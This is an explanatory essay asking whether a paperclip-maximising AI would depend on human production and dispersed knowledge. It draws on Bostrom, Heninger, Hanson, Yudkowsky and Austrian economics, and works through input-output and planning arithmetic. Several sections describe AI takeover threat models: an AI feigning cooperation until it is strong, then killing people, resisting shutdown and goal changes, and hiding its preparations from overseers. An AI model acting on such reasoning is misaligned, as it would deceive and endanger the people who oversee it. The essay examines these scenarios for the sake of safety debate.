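# Whether interdependent production and dispersed knowledge would limit an AI that optimises a narrow target

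## The paperclip scenario and the objection from real production

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment in which an AI far more capable than any human has one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. To achieve it, the AI turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips and paperclip factories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the scenario in a 2003 paper and again in a 2014 book, and it has become the standard illustration of how an AI could destroy humanity without malice.

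The AI in the paperclip scenario manufactures on an enormous scale. In the real economy, even a simple object takes many specialists to make, most of whom could not do each other's jobs, and one tradition in economics holds that no single mind could replace them. If that is also true of an AI, the paperclip maximiser might depend on the people it is supposed to destroy. People disagree about whether this dependence would stop it, slow it down, make it cooperate or make little difference.

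### From target to takeover

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that does far better than the best human brains at practically everything, including science and social skills. He argued that such an intellect need not have human motives. Its sole goal could be something "completely arbitrary", like making paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In this version, the AI ends up with such a goal because well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goal system. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI manages production in a factory, and its designers give it the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips.

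The danger in both set-ups comes from what the AI would pursue as a means to its goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that certain things help with almost any final goal, so almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would have reason to pursue them. He listed five of these instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI makes no paperclips once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay in operation. It would make fewer if someone reprogrammed it to care about staplers, so it has a reason to guard its present goal. Greater intelligence and better technology would both raise output. Paperclips take matter and energy, so the AI has a reason to acquire as much of both as it can. It would have these reasons even if it did not value survival, knowledge or wealth for their own sake.

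Bostrom told Kathleen Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, that the AI would prefer a world without humans for two reasons: they might switch it off, and their bodies contain atoms that it could make into paperclips. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, gave a third reason: the AI would want for itself the resources that people depend on.

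A weak AI could not act on any of this, and Bostrom did not suppose that it would try. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, describes what he called the treacherous turn. While the AI is weak, it behaves cooperatively, and more so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts to reshape the world to suit its own goal. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, divides the takeover into four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. Second, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement. Third, it secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to be nice. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Along the way it would use what Bostrom called superpowers, which are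 abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. They include hacking, social manipulation, technology research and economic productivity, which would let it make money to spend on the takeover. In the 2003 version, the AI ends by turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom argues that an AI asked for only a million paperclips may still have reason to keep working. Suppose it scores 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. Its expected score is then *p*, the probability it assigns to having succeeded. Because its evidence is fallible, *p* never quite reaches 1, and anything that raises *p* is better than stopping. So the AI counts the paperclips again, then builds a better counting device, then perhaps one the size of a planet. The philosopher John Danaher, who went through these arguments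 for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, considered telling the AI to stop at 95 per cent certainty instead. Bostrom's answer was that the AI might reach 95 per cent by some method no human would think of, and Danaher admitted that he did not know what to make of it all. The 2012 paper adds that the endless checking happens only if it has no relevant downside for the AI and nothing better competes for its effort.

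Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also used the paperclip example early on, used it to make a different point. According to a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, he meant that an AI's internal processes could produce a goal that looks arbitrary to humans, even though its makers had given it another one.

### A narrow target and broad abilities

The paperclip AI that Bostrom described can do research, make plans, persuade people and run businesses, and it uses all of these abilities to pursue one simple goal. Such an AI can be called a "narrow optimiser", as long as "narrow" describes only its target. An AI that was good only at bending wire would be no great threat. Bostrom explicitly declined to call Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, a superintelligence because it was smart in only one domain.

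Bostrom justifies combining high intelligence with a goal like making paperclips by what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and having that skill does not determine which ends an AI pursues. Many people feel that a really intelligent machine would recognise that making paperclips is a silly goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) answers a version of this objection from a critic named Lindenfors, in which the AI comes across a worthier goal and adopts it. Before switching, the AI would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and in most situations it would keep its current goal. An AI that switched anyway would have had a different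 goal all along, something more like "make paperclips until a better goal turns up".

That reply settles what follows from the definition, but not whether anyone will ever build a machine that fits it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks no one will. He argues that language models learn from human writing and absorb human values along with human knowledge. They also need those values, because an intelligence with no way to tell what is relevant would have an impossible number of outcomes to evaluate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes at length, makes a different objection. He says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that the urge to dominate is a product of primate evolution. Bostrom can accept both of Pinker's points, because his AI would have a use for resources that people are using even if it had no urge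 to dominate them.

The objection from production concerns the work a narrow optimiser would have to get done, assuming for the sake of argument that such an AI exists and has a motive for taking over. Having a narrow target does not make this work easier. An AI that optimises only for paperclips still needs steel, electricity, transport, spare parts and repairs, and so needs much of what an economy serving many other purposes already supplies.

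### "I, Pencil"

The best-known account of how much that is comes from Leonard Read, founder of the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation. *I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) is written in the voice of an ordinary pencil telling its family history. Its central claim is that "not a single person on the face of this earth" knows how to make a pencil, although the United States was producing about one and a half billion of them a year.

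Read supported the claim by tracing the pencil's parts back to their sources. The wood is cedar from northern California and Oregon, and cutting it takes saws, trucks and rope, which require mines, steelworks and hemp farms. A mill in San Leandro cuts the logs into slats, then kiln-dries, tints and waxes them, using power from a hydroelectric dam whose concrete other men poured. The "lead" is graphite from Ceylon mixed with clay from Mississippi, which the factory bakes for several hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit and then treats with a mixture that includes a Mexican wax. The metal band is brass, so the pencil also depends on zinc and copper miners. The eraser's rubbing ingredient is made from rapeseed oil and sulphur chloride, and its pumice comes from Italy. Read also counted the lighthouse keepers who guided the graphite ships and the people who grew the loggers' coffee.

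This is the division of labour, in which each person does one small part of the work and relies on strangers for the rest. Read drew three conclusions from it. Millions of people contribute to a pencil, but none of them, not even the president of the pencil company, supplies more than a tiny part of the know-how. Almost all of them do it for wages and the things wages buy, rather than because they want pencils. No "master mind" directs the whole process.

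Read was arguing for free markets, and his evidence supports some of his claims better than others. His claim that no individual human could make that pencil from scratch is hard to dispute. But he also said that neither the graphite miner nor the logger "can be dispensed with", and a description of one factory's supply chain cannot establish that, because it shows only how people made pencils in the 1950s. Someone who wanted only something that makes marks could leave out the lacquer, the tint and the brass, and another process might need far fewer workers. Read also considered only a human "master mind".

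A paperclip is simpler than a pencil, being a single piece of bent wire, but making one still requires much of the same production. Most of the people on Read's list never touch the pencil. They make the steel, engines, power and food that wire, like almost any manufactured product, depends on.

Two sorts of knowledge in this chain would be especially hard for one mind to gather. Dispersed knowledge is knowledge of particular places, times and conditions. Many people each hold a small piece of it, and nobody has ever collected it. Galiani's *AI at Your Side* gives the example of a shopkeeper who notices that demand has shifted. She could write this down or tell someone who asked, but often nobody records it, or the record arrives too late to be of use. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on this sort of knowledge. Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that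 its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. A baker can tell by feel when dough has been kneaded enough but can explain only part of how, so an apprentice who has only read about it will get it wrong for a while.

### The objection and three questions

The simplest form of the objection is that a paperclip maker needs wire, power, machines and skilled workers, which intelligence alone does not supply. The narrow optimiser begins as software on computers that other people built, running on electricity that other people supply, and each instrumental goal on Bostrom's list takes resources to pursue. The economist Joshua Gans writes, in retelling the scenario, that "nothing comes for free, even when you are an AI". The AI has to gather and use resources to get better at making paperclips, and again to gain power over anyone who might stop it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a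 review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison.

Bostrom's scenario contains a partial answer to this objection. In 2003 he expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that was already foreseeable, including molecular manufacturing, which would build objects by controlling matter at the scale of molecules. An AI with such machines could do without the cedar, the mill and the miners, but it would depend on the existing economy to get the first ones. Bostrom allowed in 2012 that agents that can't easily acquire resources, or turn raw matter into useful infrastructure, may often find expansion not worthwhile.

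So the objection has something to it, but how much depends on three questions that are easy to run together.

The optimiser might not need other people at all. Read's argument was about human minds, each of which can hold only a little of the know-how. An AI can copy itself at almost no cost once it has the hardware, as Bostrom pointed out in 2003, and a million copies could in principle learn a million trades. The copies would still need a way to learn what nobody has written down, and something to do the physical work.

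If the AI does need people, it may not need them permanently. Bostrom told Coda Story that he expects us to reach, or at least approximate, a state in which human labour "is not needed for anything". How long the AI would need people depends on how soon there could be self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with their own chips, power and robots that could keep running and copying themselves if all humans were gone. Living through five years of this dependence would be very different from living through two hundred, even if it ended in both cases.

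Bostrom's 2012 paper suggests that an AI's need for people would only delay what it does to them. He wrote that an AI will cooperate if it expects to do better that way, but that its behaviour will change at once if its situation changes so that it expects to do better by destroying the human species. For the need to restrain what the AI eventually does, cooperation would have to remain the AI's better option, or the years of cooperation would have to leave people able to resist when it stopped. Even then, the need tells us little about how the AI would treat people, since employers and slaveholders have both needed workers.

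## The view that an optimiser cannot do without human industry

The objection from production is strongest against takeover scenarios in which everyone dies at once. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI could look like everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. In a 2023 reply for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger pointed out that both sides can lose a war. If everyone died tomorrow, the AI's power supply would fail, and its chips would wear out with nobody to replace them. He concluded that killing all humans would be suicide for the AI.

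### The people who keep the machines running

AI systems run on electricity from a grid, and people run the power plants that feed it. Many parts of the grid can break, and people make and fit most of the replacements. Heninger gives a lifetime of five to seven years for GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, so an AI can still be running in ten years only if someone keeps making them. Making the best ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Only a few firms can do the work at each step, and they are scattered across the world. Much of their knowledge is held by engineers who learned it through apprenticeship and practice, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

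*The Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, uses rough figures to argue that even a superintelligence would depend on human chipmaking for at least ten to twenty years. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. A leading chip factory costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea use the same ASML machines, yet the post estimates that in 2025 over 90 per cent of TSMC's most advanced chips worked, against about half of Samsung's. That comparison is rough because chipmakers keep their real success rates secret. The period of dependence would be shorter if an AI could manage with simpler chips.

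Some of these dependencies would matter sooner than others. A data centre with a warehouse full of spare GPUs could run for years without a chip factory, but it might stop within a month if nobody staffed the power stations.

Heninger considered several replies, the most obvious being that a superintelligence could work out how to do all of this by itself. He granted that it might, but argued that it could not be sure until it had tried. If it killed everyone first, its whole future would depend on skills it had never used. Good robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, just as most people have fully working hands but still have to learn each trade.

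Heninger argues that people would notice if the AI practised running industry before it struck, and most of his case rests on this. It is very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is deceiving you about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electricity grid. He thought this safeguard could fail if people asked for the practice themselves, for instance by having the AI design a self-replicating space probe.

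That exception is probably much bigger than his example suggests. Factory owners and power companies have ordinary commercial reasons to want plants that run with fewer people. If an AI automated those plants, its paying customers would see everything Heninger expects them to see while it practised, and they would have no reason to be alarmed.

An AI could also keep the skilled people alive and force or persuade them to work until it had learned their jobs. Heninger thought this possible but difficult, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people in many countries, whereas a smaller plot would need only a chosen few. He also considered an AI that does not care whether it dooms itself. Such an AI would have no long-term goals, so it would have less reason to seize resources. Heninger compared the remaining danger to murder-suicide, which does happen among humans. A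 commenter on the post complained that Heninger had never really tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so had overlooked obvious partial remedies, such as stockpiling spare parts and keeping the engineers alive.

Mark Neyer, who had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, had already made a related argument in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022). He was criticising a mathematical model in which AIs take resources from the agents around them and run no risk of breaking down. Neyer argued that a real AI can break down, and that because it has only a rough understanding of what keeps it running, it might use up something it needs. He concluded that looking after the people it depends on may be the AI's safest course. He added that even getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably had proved very hard.

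Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this was a good argument against suddenly killing humans but not against "gradually automating away all humans", which tends to happen anyway and leaves people with less say over the future. Neyer welcomed the distinction and suggested that one warning sign would be a sealed data centre that repairs itself and needs nothing from outside except discarded electronics. Based on his experience at Google, he thought this was a long way off.

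So the argument gives an AI with long-term goals a strong reason not to kill people before it can replace them, but not afterwards.

### What a hundred paperclips take

Heninger's examples are power and chips, which an AI needs whatever its goal, but each goal also requires other products. Economists trace this kind of dependence with input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. These tables show how much of each industry's product goes into making one unit of every other product. Here is one for an invented economy with four industries.

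| To make one unit of | Steel used | Energy used | Machines used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steel | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Machines | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the optimiser wants 100 units of paperclips and nothing else. The paperclip factory needs 40 units of steel, 10 of energy and 10 of machines. But making those takes a further 8 units of steel, 14 of energy and 7 of machines, and making *those* takes another 4 or so of each. The rounds go on for ever but shrink quickly. To find the totals in one step, call them *s*, *e* and *m*. Each industry has to cover what the paperclip factory uses plus what the three basic industries use:

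*s* = 40 + 0.1*s* + 0.1*e* + 0.3*m*

*e* = 10 + 0.3*s* + 0.1*e* + 0.1*m*

*m* = 10 + 0.1*s* + 0.2*e* + 0.1*m*

The solution is about 56 units of steel, 33 of energy and 25 of machines. Economists write the general method as x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where d is the list of final goods wanted, each column of A is one industry's recipe, I is the identity matrix (the matrix version of the number 1), and x is the total that each industry must produce. Here d is 100 for paperclips and zero for everything else, but every entry in x is well above zero. The economy must produce more than three times as much energy as the paperclip factory uses, because the steelworks, machine shops and power stations use the rest.

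If the recipes are fixed and energy production stops, production of steel and machines stops too. Paperclip production stops once the stocks run out, even though a unit of paperclips takes only a tenth of a unit of energy. If energy production halves, so does paperclip output. This arithmetic underlies the claim that an optimiser with a single target still needs a whole economy.

The claim's scope depends on which industries the table includes. If it includes a perfume industry that uses energy and sells only to people, the optimiser can close that industry without reducing paperclip output, and it gains the energy. *The Silicon Leash* would object that industries can't be removed so selectively, because specialist suppliers survive by serving many kinds of customer. The firm that makes light-sensitive chemicals for chip factories also sells to makers of cars and medical devices, and if those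 customers vanish it may drop the product. This describes a firm that has to make a profit well, but an AI that controlled the chemical plant could run it at a loss for as long as it wanted the chemicals, though it would be paying for idle equipment.

The table also leaves out workers. If a unit of paperclips takes 0.2 hours of labour, a unit of steel 0.3, energy 0.1 and machines 0.5, then the 100 units of paperclips take about 52 hours of work, of which only 20 are in the paperclip factory. Workers need food, housing and medical care, so farms, houses and hospitals are also inputs to paperclips. But if robots do the work, extra demand for machines and energy replaces those 52 hours of labour, and the farms, houses and hospitals are no longer inputs. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that making paperclips requires other industries, but whether those industries need humans depends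 on what robots can do.

### The helium shortage of 2026

Real recipes are less rigid than the ones in the table, and a wartime disruption to helium supplies in 2026 gave a rough measure of how much less. Chipmakers use helium to draw heat away during manufacturing. The physicist Moses Chan, quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), thought neon could do the same job at perhaps 10,000 times the price. Qatar produced 35 per cent of the world's helium, according to EPRINC, an energy-policy research organisation, and shipped it through the Strait of Hormuz. In March, early in the US and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian strikes on two Qatari gas plants stopped production there. CBS News' *It's not just oil* reported that rebuilding could take years. The effective closure of the strait also stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry helium.

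Forecasters disagreed about what would follow. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant quoted in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*, likened the threat to a tsunami still a thousand miles offshore. In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) reported no immediate threat to production. In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, Hutcheson (2026) found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks. But in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*, Kara (2026) warned in June that East Asian chip factories had used up almost all of their 60-to-90-day reserves and would have to ration helium within three months. Taiwan looked especially exposed. It had bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

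The collapse did not come. Evertiq's *Worldwide silicon wafer shipments increase 7.4% in Q2 2026* (2026) reported that shipments of silicon wafers, the discs on which firms make chips, rose 7.4 per cent on the year in the second quarter. Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026) reported a rise of 13.4 per cent in the third quarter, after Kara's reserves should have run out. Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026) put the chip industry's revenue that quarter at a record $517.7 billion, up 24.1 per cent on the quarter before. Revenue is weaker evidence than wafer shipments because it also rises when chip prices rise. Wafer shipments are imperfect evidence too, since they measure what chipmakers buy rather than what they finish, and output might have grown faster still without the war. But a serious stoppage would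 be hard to reconcile with either figure. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant, although one of three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, had restricted its deliveries.

CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) described industries still feeling the shortage in October. Chipmakers got through partly because some had stocks and several suppliers, as the South Korean firm SK Hynix said it did. Buyers also changed where they bought. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reported that by July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for all three. Chipmakers can also pay more than almost anyone else, as Entrepreneur's *A helium shortage is about to hit the chip industry* predicted when the shortage began.

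EPRINC's figures suggest that chipmakers able to outbid other users could have got all the helium they needed even without Qatar's supply. Qatar's 63 million cubic metres a year is 35 per cent of the world total, which is therefore about 180 million. Losing it leaves about 117 million. Makers of chips, flat screens and optical fibre together account for 17 per cent of demand, or about 31 million. The remaining supply was therefore nearly four times what these makers needed, even if they could not reduce their use, though other users would have had to go short.

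The world lost about a third of its helium supply, for which chipmakers had no affordable substitute, and still made more chips. This is evidence against the idea that production fails whenever any one part of it does. An AI that optimised only for chip production might have made slightly more, since it would have sent the helium to chipmakers at once and left hospital scanners without it.

The episode is much weaker evidence that an AI could keep production going after killing everyone. Only one region's supply failed, and people everywhere else adjusted. Buyers found new sellers, and gas companies decided whose deliveries to cut. In Heninger's scenario, every industry loses its people on the same day, so nobody is left to find another supplier.

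### Growth first, paperclips later

A patient optimiser has a reason to expand industry greatly, not just keep it running. The reasoning goes back to a model of economic growth that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1937. In the model, each period's products become the next period's inputs, and the economy consumes nothing beyond what production requires. Von Neumann showed that such an economy has a maximum rate at which all its industries can grow together, and that a particular mix of industries achieves it.

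In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow considered a planner who wants as much as possible of certain goods at some distant date and does not care what happens before then. They argued that, instead of making those goods from the start, the planner should move early to something close to von Neumann's fastest-growing mix, stay near it for most of the time, and switch to the desired goods only near the end. They compared this to a driver on a long journey who goes out of the way to join a turnpike (a toll motorway) because the time saved on it more than makes up for the detour. Roy Radner proved a version of the result in 1961. On his assumptions, the number of periods the planner spends far from the fastest-growing mix has an upper limit that does not depend on how distant the final date is.

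The invented economy can show the size of the effect if we assume that making anything takes one period and uses up all the inputs, including machines. If all the steel, energy and machines go back into making more of the same, in proportions of roughly 100 to 106 to 86, all three grow by a factor of about 2.16 each period. An optimiser with ten periods could hold the industries at their starting size, turn the surplus into paperclips each period, and turn everything into paperclips in the last. That would yield a little under six times as many paperclips as using up the whole starting stock at once. If it instead put everything into growth for nine periods and made paperclips only in the tenth, it would get about a thousand times as many as from using up the starting stock at once. It could do better still by shifting towards steel just before the end, because paperclips take four times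 as much steel as energy.

This economy never runs short of ore or land, so the thousandfold gain is not a forecast. The result also depends on how long the optimiser expects to run. If it expected someone to switch it off next week, it would start making paperclips immediately, but if it expected to last, it would spend a long time mainly building mines, power stations and machine tools on a large scale.

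In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reaches a similar view without the mathematics. He suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". It would need enormous amounts of steel and energy, better ways to extract raw materials, missions to other planets, and science and engineering on a vast scale. It might also need play and art to keep its researchers creative.

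Arun says that humans might no longer exist to enjoy the wealth, and that the science, and any friendships, would belong to AI agents and robots. He says such a system would plainly be catastrophic for humanity. Von Neumann's model leads to a similar conclusion. It counts the food that workers eat as an input, like coal, and everything produced beyond such necessities goes back into growth. People have a place in that economy only while feeding them adds more to output than spending the same resources on robots would. The economy is wealthy in the sense that it has a great many mines and machines, but this wealth never makes anyone's life more comfortable and is eventually turned into paperclips.

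Arun also thinks it might not become even that. If no central authority enforced the goal, machines that put slightly more of their resources into copying themselves and slightly less into making paperclips would gradually take over, and paperclip-making would survive only as a habit, if at all.

### Whether one project could outgrow the economy

Unlike the planner in the turnpike result, a newly built AI would not start out in control of the whole economy. It would be one project among many, and to take over by itself it would have to outgrow all the others. In 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether that could happen, and they have continued to disagree about it.

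In Hanson's account, economies grow by accumulating innovations and, more importantly, by spreading them. Most innovations are small, come from many people in many places, and are useful mainly in combination with others. A firm or city that does well relies mostly on discoveries made elsewhere and sells its own products to the rest of the world. It is hard for a small part of the world to grow much faster than the whole for long, because it has to buy from the rest and sell to it.

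Hanson nonetheless thinks that a future transition could cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to about two months. He expects the growth to be spread over many projects that trade with each other. For one AI to get far ahead of everyone else, a single advance would have to be very large, improve almost every kind of ability, and stay secret inside one project for a long time. Each of these has been rare in the history of technology. The usual story also requires the AI to start acting for itself and its goals to change radically without its owners noticing. Hanson put the probability of all of this happening at much less than one per cent.

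Yudkowsky replied that an economy of human brains is a poor guide to what an AI could do. Human researchers invent better tools, but their brains stay the same from one generation to the next. An AI that improved its own design would become a better researcher, and would then use that greater ability to make the next improvement. He also pointed out that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains far less than human power differs from chimpanzee power, and that early humans did not get their advantage by trading with other apes. He doubted that rival AI projects could trade much of what mattered, because two AIs built on different principles could not simply swap parts of their minds. A breakthrough in one might therefore stay there. He thought that an AI with advanced enough nanotechnology could build its own factories and stop needing everyone else's.

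In 2017 Yudkowsky found support in AlphaGo Zero, a program made by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and within days it was better than earlier programs that had studied human games. It did not need the centuries of knowledge that people had accumulated about Go. Hanson answered that success at one game is little evidence of how many separate insights a generally capable AI would need. Go also differs from production because its rules are short, complete and known in advance. A program can use them to simulate millions of games, but no one has a comparable set of rules for simulating a steelworks.

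Ben Hoffman made the dispute more precise in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* by imagining an AI whose intelligence depends on software, which it writes itself, and hardware, which it has to buy. At every moment it divides its effort between improving its software and earning money for hardware. In one version of the model its intelligence is SᵃHᵇ, where S is the quality of the software, H is the amount of hardware, and *a* and *b* measure how much each contributes. The AI then does best by spending a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its effort on software. If the two contribute equally, it spends half its effort earning money, even if hardware gets steadily cheaper or its work becomes better paid. When *a* and *b* add up to 1, intelligence grows exponentially. If the sum is less than 1, it grows more slowly than that, and if the sum is greater than 1, it tends to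 infinity in a finite time.

Hoffman's equations also allow a comparison between an AI that trades and one that has cut itself off from the economy and has only its existing hardware. If *a* and *b* are both one half, the trading AI grows exponentially, while the isolated one improves by the same fixed amount each year. But if *a* is 1 or more, even the isolated AI grows exponentially or faster, and losing its suppliers does little to slow it until the hardware wears out. Yudkowsky's position depends on a large *a*. Hanson doubts that *a* is that large, and he also doubts that the software would stay private. Hoffman agrees that privacy matters. If projects share or license their improvements, anyone can assemble a leading AI and a single winner is unlikely, but secrecy could let one project pull well ahead.

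AI was still growing through purchases in 2026. An industry chairman quoted by Evertiq said that AI-related demand for silicon had spread beyond processors and memory to power devices and photonics. Hanson would expect this of a technology that draws on the whole economy. The spread in demand is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because even an AI that could improve very quickly on fixed hardware would buy more hardware while it was for sale.

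Even if Hanson is right, that alone would not make people safe. He argues that no single project is likely to outgrow the network of projects that trade with it, but this does not mean that humans will always have something to sell to that network. Horses were part of the world's growing economy for thousands of years, and the economy kept growing after engines replaced them.

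## The view that no single planner can have the knowledge production needs

The planner in the turnpike result starts with a complete table of recipes, so it only has to calculate the best plan. Economists of the Austrian school, a free-market tradition that began in Vienna, have argued for a century that no real planner could have such a table.

This view comes from arguments against socialism. Ludwig von Mises opened the socialist calculation debate in 1920. He claimed that a government that owned every mine and factory could not run them rationally, however able and well-meaning its officials were. If he was right for reasons that apply to any planner, an AI that took over the world's industry would have the same problem.

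The debate produced three arguments that people often treat as one. Mises argued that a planner without market prices cannot compare costs. Hayek argued that production depends on dispersed knowledge, which changes too fast for anyone to collect. Hayek and his successors later added that some of the necessary knowledge does not exist until people compete. The three arguments differ greatly in how well they apply to a planner whose only goal is to make paperclips.

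### Mises and the cost of a house

Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) set out Mises's reasoning in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*. If one body owns all the means of production, nobody buys or sells them, so machines and materials have no prices that reflect how scarce they are. Without such prices, nobody can do economic calculation, which means comparing, in a common unit, the costs of different ways of producing something.

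*The Impossibility of Economic Calculation under Socialism*, a chapter of Mises's main book, begins with a director who wants to build a house. There are many ways to build it, each requiring different materials, kinds of labour and amounts of time. A builder in a market economy can compare them by adding up prices, but the director has only quantities of unlike things, such as tons of cement and hours of carpentry, with no common unit for comparing them. Mises also pointed out that factories could synthesise drinking water. He thought the only reason they did not was that calculation in money showed other methods to be cheaper.

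Mises explicitly denied that having a single goal would solve this problem, even though the planner would no longer have to guess what consumers want. In an earlier chapter of the same book, *Human Action* (Mises, 1949), he gave the director all the technical knowledge of the age, a full inventory of materials and workers, and experts who answered every question correctly. He also supposed that a mysterious power had made everyone agree with the director about ends. The director would still have to choose the means, which Mises called "the crucial and only problem of socialism". In the chapter on calculation, he likewise assumed that someone had already decided which consumer goods to make, and concluded that the director would still be groping in the dark. On that view, an AI that ran the world's factories only to make paperclips would have as much trouble choosing the means as a socialist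 ministry.

### A planner with one product

A small example shows where Mises's argument fails. Suppose the optimiser has 100 units of steel, 80 machine-hours and two ways of making paperclips.

| | Steel per run | Machine-hours per run | Paperclips per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Process 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

If it uses only process 1, it runs out of steel after 50 runs and has made 500 paperclips, with 30 machine-hours left over. If it uses only process 2, it runs out of machine-hours after 40 runs and has made 320. The best plan is 40 runs of process 1 and 20 runs of process 2, which uses all the steel and machine-hours and makes 560 paperclips.

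With one more unit of steel, the optimiser can do two-thirds of a run more of process 1 and a third of a run less of process 2, which yields four more paperclips. The shadow price of an input is the extra output of the target good that one more unit of that input would allow, so the shadow price of steel is 4. By the same reasoning, the shadow price of a machine-hour is 2.

The optimiser can use these two numbers to make the comparisons for which Mises thought the director needed a market. Suppose an engineer proposes a third process that uses one unit of steel and one machine-hour to make five paperclips. Those inputs could have made 4 + 2 = 6 paperclips elsewhere, so the optimiser should reject the process. If it made seven, the optimiser should adopt it. The optimiser can compare steel with machine time without buying or selling anything because it can measure both in paperclips. A government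 that serves millions of people with different wants has no such obvious unit.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who developed this way of planning, showed that a planner can treat production as a problem of getting the most out of limited resources, and that the solution includes numbers that act as accounting prices (Fernández Salguero, 2026, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*). In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that, given all the data, the remaining problem was "purely one of logic". He wrote that even a single mind with all the data would need to attach a numerical value to each scarce resource and consult those values whenever it moved resources around.

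Mises could have answered that two processes are too few to prove anything, since his 1920 essay, reprinted in *The Mises Reader*, allowed that a person can judge the worth of tools and materials directly when conditions are simple. But the method for finding shadow prices is the same for two processes or two million. A bigger problem takes more computing, but that is a different objection from the claim that no common unit exists.

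He did reply to mathematical planning, arguing that the equations describe an imaginary final state in which nobody has any reason to change anything, whereas the director has to start from factories that earlier generations built for other purposes. He added that the director cannot know how he himself will value things when that state is reached. A planner with a fixed goal doesn't have this last problem. The inherited factories do constrain a planner, but it can include them in the problem, as the turnpike planner does with its initial stocks, though it cannot include inventions that nobody has made yet.

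An AI that had just taken over could also use the last market prices for a while. Mises accepted that a new socialist government could do the same, but asked what use the prices of 1900 would be to a director in 1949.

Mises limited his claim to "men endowed with a human mind only" and set aside the case of an omniscient god. A superintelligence would be somewhere between the two. He said in a note that electronic computers made no difference, because he thought they would be solving the wrong equations, however fast they were. But those equations are the right ones for a planner with one measurable goal and a correct table of recipes. Mises assumed his director had the correct table, and the director could have built the house with it.

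### When the recipe is wrong

Suppose instead that the table is wrong because the rollers in process 1 have worn down. Each run now spoils some wire and uses 2.5 units of steel. The plan of 40 runs and 20 runs therefore needs 120 units of steel, but the optimiser has only 100.

The optimiser's loss depends on which process runs short of steel. If process 1 takes all the steel it needs, process 2 gets none and total output is 400 paperclips. If process 2 goes first, process 1 completes 32 runs and the total is 480. An optimiser that had known about the rollers would have planned 30 runs of process 1 and 25 of process 2, and made 500 paperclips. Its shadow prices would also have been different, at 3 for steel and 2.5 for a machine-hour.

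Hayek thought this was the real difficulty, and that economists had assumed it away by writing as if someone already had the data. The facts he had in mind included a machine that stands idle part of the time, a worker whose skill nobody is using, and a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. He also gave the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling empty space on tramp steamers. He argued that a central office working from statistics cannot know about such things, because statisticians lump together items that differ in location and quality.

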